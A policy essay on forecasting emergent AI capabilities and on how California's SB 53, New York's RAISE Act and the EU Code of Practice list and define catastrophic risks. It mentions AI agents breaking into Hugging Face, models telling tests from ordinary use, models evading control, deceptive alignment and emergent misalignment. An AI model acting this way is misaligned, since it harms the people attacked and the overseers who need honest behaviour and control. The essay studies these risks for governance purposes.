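| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| Acceptable English sentences | 2.3 times |
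| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

If a developer uses four times as much computing power for each new generation of models, a factor of 4.3 gives it about one generation's notice, and a factor of 1.9 gives it less than half a generation's. That may be enough time to prepare more tests or improve security, but hardly enough to amend a law.

Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted performance far better on tasks where the smaller models already had some success. For those tasks, it based its predictions on models that used 1,000 times less computing, which would be about five generations in the same example. A developer should therefore pay close attention when a model begins to succeed occasionally at a dangerous task, because prediction becomes much easier at that point. The developer needs tests easy enough to detect those early successes.

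The researchers also applied the method to a much harder programming test, on which even Meta's largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the prediction.

A developer could use fine-tuning to look for known hazards. For example, it could train a copy of its current model on hacking exercises, keep that copy secure, and see how close the ordinary model is to the same ability. But the method needs a set of examples, which nobody can assemble for a hazard that hasn't been described. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether it works for models with a different design or kind of training.

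Forecasts are unreliable even for tasks that small models can already do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret, or followed no trend.

The trends also depended on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three of them followed visibly different trends from one study to the other. On one common-sense test, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. In one case, the trends differed because the models in one study were too similar for any trend to show.

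The 39% figure comes from ordinary academic tests, so a regulator can't use it to estimate what share of dangerous abilities is predictable. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques might improve it. But it gives regulators good reason to be sceptical of a neat curve in a risk assessment, and to ask whether the developer has checked that the same kind of curve worked for that task before.

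### Forecasts for agents

Many of the more serious hazards involve agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by their "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as how long a human would take to do the software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

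The horizon has grown quite steadily, so forecasters can compare their predictions with what happened. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that METR expected the horizon to double every seven months. Four models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached the predicted lengths between one and three months early. At that rate of growth, a model that is three months early can complete tasks about a third longer than predicted for that date. The forecast was fairly good for a technology that changes this fast.

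A small error in the doubling time becomes a large error in the forecast over several years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a time horizon of two hours would grow to 128 hours in two years, but if it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 22 hours.

Measuring the horizon is difficult too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of eight hours could be anything from about three and a half to eighteen hours. A legislator trying to attach duties to an eight-hour horizon would have trouble determining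 which models had reached it.

Improvements that look equal can also differ greatly in difficulty. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Experts have also made good general forecasts. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* predicted that performance on tasks such as software engineering would keep improving fairly smoothly over at least another hundredfold increase in the computing used for training. METR's update of November 2026 still found exponential progress on some skills. That fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because METR plots progress against time, not computing. In *sorenj's Shortform*, a forum commenter found that METR's measure was also close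 to the path in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI development, even though the second half of 2025 had felt slower.

These forecasts all concern a general level of skill. They can't be used to predict whether a model with a two-hour horizon can find a zero-day vulnerability or help someone make a weapon, and progress is uneven across skills. In METR's update, according to Newsroom America, models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

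### When the trend itself changes

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that it will continue. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, measured after the main stage of training and before the later stages that turn the models into assistants. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards.

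In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models, all of which OpenAI had measured on the same sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Someone extending the old trend in January would have expected OpenAI to take about seven years to make an improvement that takes one year at the new rate.

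The size of the change is uncertain. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Its researchers note that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls this possible but doubtful, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

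If the acceleration is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that once it solved the problem, two years of research produced gains all at once. In that case, people inside the company could have foreseen the change well before anyone outside. They had the loss figures and knew about the research, while rivals and regulators had to wait until November for the figures. A foreseeability test that counts what the developer knew would take account of this.

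Before 2026, loss barely changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, even though the models became much more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

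In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength just after pretraining, but loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer that tracked only loss would have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we still wouldn't know what the model could do at each level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, said nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart. His claim is hard to check, but research on individual tasks suggests that such predictions are very difficult. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, researchers have found that loss corresponds to capability if the pretraining data stays the same, so a developer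 that changes its data can't count on an earlier correspondence.

The trend had changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a broad index of AI ability grew 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The blog post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* traces that change to OpenAI's models and finds a similar speed-up in Anthropic's in late 2025. Including the break in OpenAI's loss, the pace changed three times in about two years.

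A prudent developer should therefore allow for another change in the pace of progress. It could forecast a range of dates instead of a single one and include a case in which progress doubles in speed. It could also test its forecasting method on past results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to older results and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. A regulator could ask a developer for the same test, which needs no new experiments.

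### Surprises after training

Some abilities depend on how people use a model after training. A user can give it more computation, for example by letting it work for longer or try again. In the ten-step example, a model with a 0.8 chance of completing each step finishes the task 11% of the time. If it can recognise a failed step and retry it once, its chance on each step rises to 0.96 and it finishes the task 66% of the time, about six times as often, without any retraining.

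A user can also repeat the whole task. With an 11% chance each time, 20 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success, as long as the user can tell which attempt worked. A break-in is easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. A model with a 0.5 chance of success at each step, which looked harmless in 100 tests, would need about 2,400 attempts for the same 90% chance. If each attempt costs €1, the total is about €2,400, which many criminals can afford.

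In practice, repeated attempts help less than this, because a model that lacks a vital piece of knowledge will lack it every time, and failed attempts may alert the victim. But the calculation shows why a developer should report test results at several levels of spending. Tom Cunningham's July 2026 survey in METR's *Notes* covers ways to compare agents whose performance varies with the user's spending. The EU's compute threshold counts only training operations, so a developer or user can raise a model's abilities by spending more to run it without bringing it closer to the threshold.

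New tools can have a similar effect. *ACaM* (2026) describes how an agent can have a dangerous capability that its tools' descriptions don't mention, for instance because a weather tool contains harmful code. The model's developer may never see the tool, since another company can connect it months after release.

Finally, people can run many agents together. If a single agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents working separately will find it. Agents can do better by sharing what they learn, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer that briefly tests one copy of its model therefore learns little about what a thousand copies could do in a week.

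### What a law can fairly ask for

Some emergent capabilities can be predicted quite well and others hardly at all, so a foreseeability test shouldn't set the same standard for developers in every case.

A surprise of timing occurs when a known hazard arrives earlier than expected, as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking did. No forecaster can reliably predict the date, and a law that punished every wrong date would mostly encourage developers to predict that everything was imminent. A law can fairly require developers to forecast a range of dates for each known hazard, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must, and to have precautions ready by the early end of that range.

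The developer should also keep checking during training. The fine-tuning method predicted abilities that appeared after computing had grown by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, so checking at every doubling would be about right for the least predictable of the four tests. That means three or four checks as a training run grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. If the ability still arrives earlier than forecast, the developer should have to deal with it at once, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast was careless.

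In a surprise of route, a known hazard arises in an unexpected way. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right inputs would get the model to discuss any topic. Language models were already well known to be able to produce offensive or harmful text, but a fantasy game was an unexpected source of it.

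A developer can't list every route to a harm, and the law shouldn't require it to. The law can require testers to start from the harm and try to reach it in any way they can, with the tools and computing power that a determined user would have. If an attacker could make 2,400 attempts, a test with 100 is too small.

A surprise of kind is a type of hazard that nobody had described. The nearest recent example is probably emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Even this example is debatable, because people had long worried about AI systems with harmful aims. Under that broad description, emergent misalignment could be a surprise of route, meaning a known hazard that arose in an unexpected way.

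None of the forecasting methods helps here, because each starts with a task that somebody has chosen to measure. The law has to rely instead on open-ended testing and general precautions, and even testing done in good faith can fail. Another of METR's notes, from November 2026, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

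Developers and regulators can at least estimate how often such surprises happen. Suppose a developer has released 20 models and never found a new kind of hazard. If 14% of models had one, a run of 20 without any would still happen about one time in 20. If a regulator pools the records of five such developers and finds no surprise among 100 models, a rate of only 3% would produce that result equally often. This works only if the developers searched properly and reported what they found. It also assumes that the next model will be much like the earlier ones, which is doubtful if its developer has just changed its training methods.

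## Writing a list of named risks and keeping firms from working around it

When people can already describe a hazard, legislators can name it in the law, so nobody has to argue about whether a prudent developer would have thought of it. California did this in SB 53, and New York copied California's list almost word for word.

Each entry in a list of named risks needs a type of harm, a path by which the model could cause it, and a severity level at which the law starts to apply. Without the path, an entry on deaths would cover every way a model could kill people, and the list would turn back into a principle. Developers would have to assess the risk of even a single stolen password if the entry set no severity level.

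### What California put on its list

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

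- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage.

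Some invented cases show where the list stops, assuming that the risk was foreseeable and material each time.

| Case | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model guides a terrorist through making a nerve agent, and 80 people die | Yes | Expert help with a weapon |
| A model acting alone shuts down a hospital's computers, and 60 patients die | Yes | Unsupervised cyberattack |
| A hacker uses a model to find the flaw and directs the same attack step by step | Probably not | A human supervised it |
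| A chatbot encourages 60 users to harm themselves, at different times | No | Separate incidents, and no listed path |
| A model's mistaken trades wipe $5 billion off share prices | No | Loss of share value |

The supervised hacker is the most troubling case, because a model like Claude Mythos Preview could help a human hacker as well as attack by itself, and the patients would die either way. A court might stretch the list to cover the hacker, since the legislature mentioned "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its concerns and asked for a liberal reading of the Act. But a developer's lawyer would have a good argument against doing so. Other cases fall awkwardly in between, such as a criminal who types one instruction and leaves the model to do the rest.

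The casualty threshold is a matter of judgement. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but by September 2025 the legislature had cut the number to 50. Any such threshold produces odd results because it is based only on the size of the harm. If 2% is "material", the list covers a model with a 2% chance of killing 60 people, or 1.2 expected deaths, but not one that will almost certainly kill 40.

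### "Foreseeable" inside a closed list

In a broad principle, the word "foreseeable" limits a duty that would otherwise be enormous. SB 53 already limits the duty with its list, so the word can only narrow it further, to hazards that are both on the list and foreseeable.

The foreseeability test could let developers avoid reporting some unexpected harms. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model acting alone carries out a cyberattack in a way nobody expected, and 60 people die. The developer could argue that the risk wasn't foreseeable and so was never a catastrophic risk. It would probably still have to report the deaths, because loss of control that causes death or injury is a separate kind of incident with no foreseeability test. But that category wouldn't cover an attack that caused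 $2 billion of damage and hurt nobody.

The definition also limits which employee warnings are protected. The Act protects certain safety staff, the people most likely to notice a new kind of hazard first, when they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds a type of hazard that the legislature never listed can't rely on that protection, and would need California's general whistleblower law or a separate breach of the Act.

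SB 53 has a closed list of hazards but leaves the amount of care mostly to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then comply with it, but it chooses the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue.

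### New York's version and the threat of a federal one

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different definition. According to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*, the bill set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026, she signed an amended version with California's definition of catastrophic risk.

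The amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, differs from SB 53 mainly in how the state can supervise and update it.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What the yearly review can recommend changing | Which models and developers the Act covers | Any part of the Act, including the list |
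| Power to write further rules | Very limited | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both states require developers to report incidents within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

As of early December 2026, California's list is in force and New York's will take effect in a few weeks. Federal law could still displace both. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws standing in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself.

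Congress could do that by passing a statute. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June. In July, two House members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for assessing catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive bill, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

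### How developers' own lists have aged

The leading developers began writing lists of risks before any law required them to. Successive versions show how quickly the people closest to the technology changed their minds.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Starts with catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons, and models that can survive and copy themselves |
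| December 2023 | OpenAI | Starts with hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Starts with autonomy, biological threats, hacking and automated AI research |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Adds automated AI research, and makes self-copying a trigger for more tests instead of stronger safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control |
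| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion, and replaces autonomy with AI self-improvement |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks five months before Google DeepMind added something very similar to its own. OpenAI chose to handle persuasion through its usage policies, such as limits on political campaigning, while Google DeepMind cited its own research on how AI systems manipulate people. Both companies had access to much the same public evidence. A legislator who copied OpenAI's list in the summer of 2025 would have written a different law from one who copied Google DeepMind's that autumn.

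The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also set conditions for including a risk in its main categories. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier technology, and either immediate or irreversible. These conditions are sensible for a list, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure the risk. But they exclude any hazard that nobody has yet described. In the framework's first version, OpenAI had promised a process for finding "unknown unknowns", which is closer to the open-ended testing in the model clause above.

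None of the added categories was new when developers listed it. Researchers had worried about deception, manipulation and self-improving AI for years. The developers were mostly deciding which known hazards had become urgent, so their record is better evidence about known hazards arriving at unexpected times than about hazards nobody had foreseen.

A list can also give weak coverage to a well-known hazard. Anthropic's October 2024 policy named hacking as something to investigate but set no formal threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards. When the company decided to hold back Mythos eighteen months later, it did so outside that policy.

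The companies' severity levels also differ from the law's. OpenAI's 2025 framework addressed harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that kills 500 people would fall below that level but be ten times SB 53's threshold, so a developer can't assume its own framework covers everything California requires.

### How long a list takes to change

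OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, an average of two months between versions. Not every version was a major advance, but the February model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026), so an important change can arrive in what looks like a routine update.

| Way of changing the requirements | Example or procedure | Months | New versions in that time, at one every two months |
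|---|---|---|---|
| New state law | SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 | 6 |
| New state law | RAISE Act, from passage to taking effect | almost 19 | 9 |
| Delegated act under the EU AI Act | Period for objections only, after drafting | 3 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| Code of practice | Drafting the EU's first Code | 9 | 4 |
| Developer's own framework | Google DeepMind's changes from February to September 2025 | 7 | 3 |

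The European Commission can change certain details of an EU law through a delegated act, unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. For general-purpose models, it can use one to change the compute threshold and the other criteria for deciding which models carry extra duties. It can't use one to rewrite the definition of systemic risk, which the Parliament and the governments would have to change through an ordinary amendment.

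The EU's Code is easier to revise, but the experts who chaired its drafting wanted the Commission to set out how. Their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. At its current pace, OpenAI would release twelve new versions between two-yearly reviews. The Code would therefore have to rely mainly on emergency updates to address an unexpected hazard, and somebody would first have to decide that there was an emergency.

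A regulator can usually publish guidance faster than any of this, because nobody has to vote on it. But guidance can only explain what a listed risk means; it can't add a risk to the list. If New York's new office announced that "cyberattack" includes an attack that a human supervises closely, a developer could reply that the statute plainly requires the opposite.

The Act does let the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask developers to describe dangerous abilities that fit none of the listed paths. Officials would then learn what the list is missing, though the list itself would stay the same. It is uncertain whether the Act allows such a broad request.

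California gave its officials less power to update its definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the version described by the California State Assembly in September 2025 left changes to the legislature. Under the final Act, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only make recommendations, and the Act doesn't require it to review the list of risks.

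A state can sometimes use an older and broader law while it updates its list. In November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so the state could sue without amending it. But the lawsuit has the same weakness as the fine against Citigroup, because it came after the harm.

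### Staying under the threshold

A firm can also make a list irrelevant by keeping its models or its business outside the law's scope. Banks did this with capital requirements before 2008 by moving loans into conduits. For AI, the most obvious boundary is training compute, which participants in Toner and Fist's workshops considered relatively easy to define, measure and verify.

Engineers estimate the compute for a typical language model with a simple formula:

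training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). A developer that stops at 16 trillion has used 9.6 × 10^24 operations. Its model would be almost as good as one trained on 17 trillion, but only the second model would automatically count as having the high-impact capabilities that bring the extra duties.

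Toner and Fist warned in 2023 that strict duties would encourage this sort of creative accounting. They compared such duties to the US requirement to report financial transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

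Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes a bigger difference than stopping slightly early. Suppose a developer has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large model. It then uses perhaps 10^24 operations to generate a trillion tokens of worked examples with that model. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the examples, takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to produce synthetic data as part of training, but the total is still only 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. The small model may have gained much of the large one's skill.

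The technique is common. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published six small models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most produced with the help of its much larger R1 model. Developers have an ordinary reason to do this, since small models are cheaper to run. DeepSeek's models show that a smaller model can gain abilities from a larger one, but they are not evidence that anyone was avoiding a legal threshold.

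New York's original bill tried to block a known way around its threshold. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a two-part definition of "frontier model": one part covered training runs above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million, and the other covered certain models produced from a frontier model. The second part applied where the compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to Willkie (2025). The state removed this protection when it amended the Act to make it more specific and bring it into line with California's law.

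Fine-tuning can make it unclear which firm counts as a model's developer. Both states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or plans to use, that much computing to train the model. A company that takes another firm's frontier model and uses a tiny amount of computing to retrain it for hacking probably doesn't qualify. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company generally counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the company could use up to 10^25 on its changes without counting as a provider, far more than anyone needs to bring out a hidden ability.

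People can also get better results from a model by using more computing power when they run it, as in the ten-step example above. None of these thresholds measures that added computing power.

### When the threshold catches too many models

The same threshold can cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. The chairs of the EU Code said they had drafted their chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models, with hundreds of models estimated to exceed it within a few years.

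That affects oversight of unexpected hazards as well as small companies' budgets, because officials who must read hundreds of risk assessments will have less time for the few that describe the strongest models.

The chairs suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest it, looking at measures other than compute, and stating publicly that the Commission will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 would match California's and New York's and free many ordinary models from the duties. It would also make it even easier to avoid the duties through distillation, since a developer could then use ten times as much compute on the smaller model.

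Toner and Fist write that legislators can either set a high threshold and add other criteria to cover models it misses, or set a low threshold and exempt harmless models. They compare the low threshold to US copyright law, which exposes many online companies to liability but protects those that behave responsibly, for example by taking down infringing material. A low threshold seems better for dealing with unexpected capabilities, because the developer has to come forward and explain why its model is harmless. But it only works if the regulator can answer exemption requests quickly, and hundreds of them would take up the time the low threshold was meant to save.

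### Keeping the model, the revenue or the company out of reach

A developer can also keep a model in-house. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when the developer makes a new model available to others, and sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't trigger the requirement. A company that uses its strongest model only in-house, to write software or do research, doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it.

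California covers internal use in other ways. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York also lets developers ask for a different schedule, but the new office has to agree to it. This difference matters because a model can be in use throughout a company for a long time between reports. The six weeks of internal use before the Mythos announcement were only about half of California's normal reporting period.

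A revenue threshold is harder to manipulate, but it can miss companies that train very large models. Both states reserve their main duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer can't avoid these duties by moving the model to a subsidiary, because companies under common control count as affiliates. But a start-up with billions from investors and no product can train such a model and stay below the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything.

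Such a start-up would still have to publish basic information and report critical safety incidents if its model passed 10^26 operations. But the civil penalties in both Acts apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the start-up didn't comply. New York's original test was based on the developer's spending on compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, and would have covered a rich start-up much sooner. Spending on compute is also a better measure of the hazard than revenue, since customers' payments don't make a model dangerous.

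New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer could also, in theory, avoid it by keeping its staff and computers elsewhere and blocking New York customers, but few would give up such a large market to avoid a $1 million penalty.

Companies have withheld models from the EU for regulatory reasons. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming Llama models that handle both images and text in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about data protection, not systemic risk, but it illustrates a difficulty with regulating published models. People can copy them into a market the developer has excluded, so the law may no longer reach the developer even though the model may still be used there.

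| Way around | What is documented | What is only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | DeepSeek put some of a large model's skill into small ones | Distilling a model, or stopping its training early, to avoid a threshold |
| Internal use | Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before its announcement | Keeping a model in-house to avoid a public report |
| Revenue | A start-up raised billions before it had a product | Training a frontier model in such a company to avoid the main duties |
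| Place | Meta withheld models from the EU over regulation in general | Moving development to avoid a law on AI risk |

In each case, the documented facts show that developers could use the route, but not that any developer has used it to escape a law on catastrophic risk. They have little reason to while the duties are light and the penalties low. The banks had much more to gain, since a conduit could cut the capital they needed by 90% or more. If legislators make the AI duties expensive, they should expect developers to start using these routes to avoid them.

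### What lists do well, and how firms get around principles

Despite these gaps, a list has advantages over a principle. A compute threshold gives developers early notice, and the numbers in a list are easy to check. An accountant can verify a developer's revenue in an afternoon. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to take into account whether developers can find out early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

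A list also treats firms more equally. Two companies that each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations are both above the threshold, even if one has better lawyers or friendlier relations with the regulator. Under a duty of reasonable care, officials might accept two weeks of testing from one and demand two months from the other, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the difference was fair.

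Outsiders can help with enforcement when a company publishes its commitments. After OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the launch with OpenAI's published commitments. The group alleged that OpenAI had failed to keep them and so had broken SB 53, Fortune reported. This is an allegation rather than a finding, but the group could make it only because OpenAI's risk rating and commitments were public.

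Where a list leaves something to judgement, or where there is only a principle, a firm can interpret the wording in its own favour without moving a model or splitting a company. Suppose a developer's tests suggest a 1% chance that its model could carry out a deadly cyberattack by itself. The developer can call that risk immaterial and get to market before a more cautious competitor that has the same result but spends months on safeguards. Both can give written reasons for their decisions.

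A developer can also change its own promises. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. If it expects its next model to cross a threshold, it can raise the threshold first. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Publication makes such a change visible, but the Act doesn't require anyone to approve it.

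Firms subject to a principle have a strong interest in who applies it. The FSA applied the same broad principles strictly to companies that sold to the public and much more leniently to the large banks. An AI developer that expects a strict reading in one place may prefer a regulator somewhere else, even if the two laws have the same wording. OpenAI and Anthropic may support a federal law simply because they want one set of requirements instead of fifty. Still, if Congress replaced the state laws with a national law that had the same wording, the developers' duties would depend on how willing the new federal regulator was to question their assessments.

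## Identifying the risks of a new model under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines a list of risks with a principle. A developer that signs its Safety and Security chapter must assess four named risks for every model that carries the AI Act's extra duties, and must also search for any other systemic risk the model might pose. Measure 2.1 of the chapter describes how to identify risks (the Future of Life Institute reproduces the chapter in full). The developer sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

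### The four named risks and the open search

These four risks are always on the developer's list:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps people cause attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
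- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer may conclude that one of these risks is low for its model, but it can't leave that risk out. None of the entries sets a minimum number of deaths. The entry on cyber offence also covers a model that makes human hackers more effective, so it deals with a hacker who directs an attack step by step better than California's list does.

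In the open search, the developer first lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. It has to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to privacy and non-human welfare. The developer uses general research, such as incident databases and expert interviews, along with what it knows about this model and similar ones. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and its panel of independent experts.

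Next, the developer examines each risk on this first list using Appendix 1.2, which repeats three conditions from the Act: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The developer also considers six other characteristics, such as how fast the harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether a few people could cause it. These six have no assigned weights, much like the factors in Montana's speed law.

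Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk. Some are capabilities, such as long-term planning. Others are propensities, meaning tendencies in how the model behaves, such as colluding with other models. The rest concern the model's circumstances, such as its tools and number of users. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because its source isn't listed.

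The three conditions leave out the Act's reference to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But the Code tells developers to read the appendix in light of the Act's definition when in doubt, so a developer could probably still argue that nobody could have foreseen the effects.

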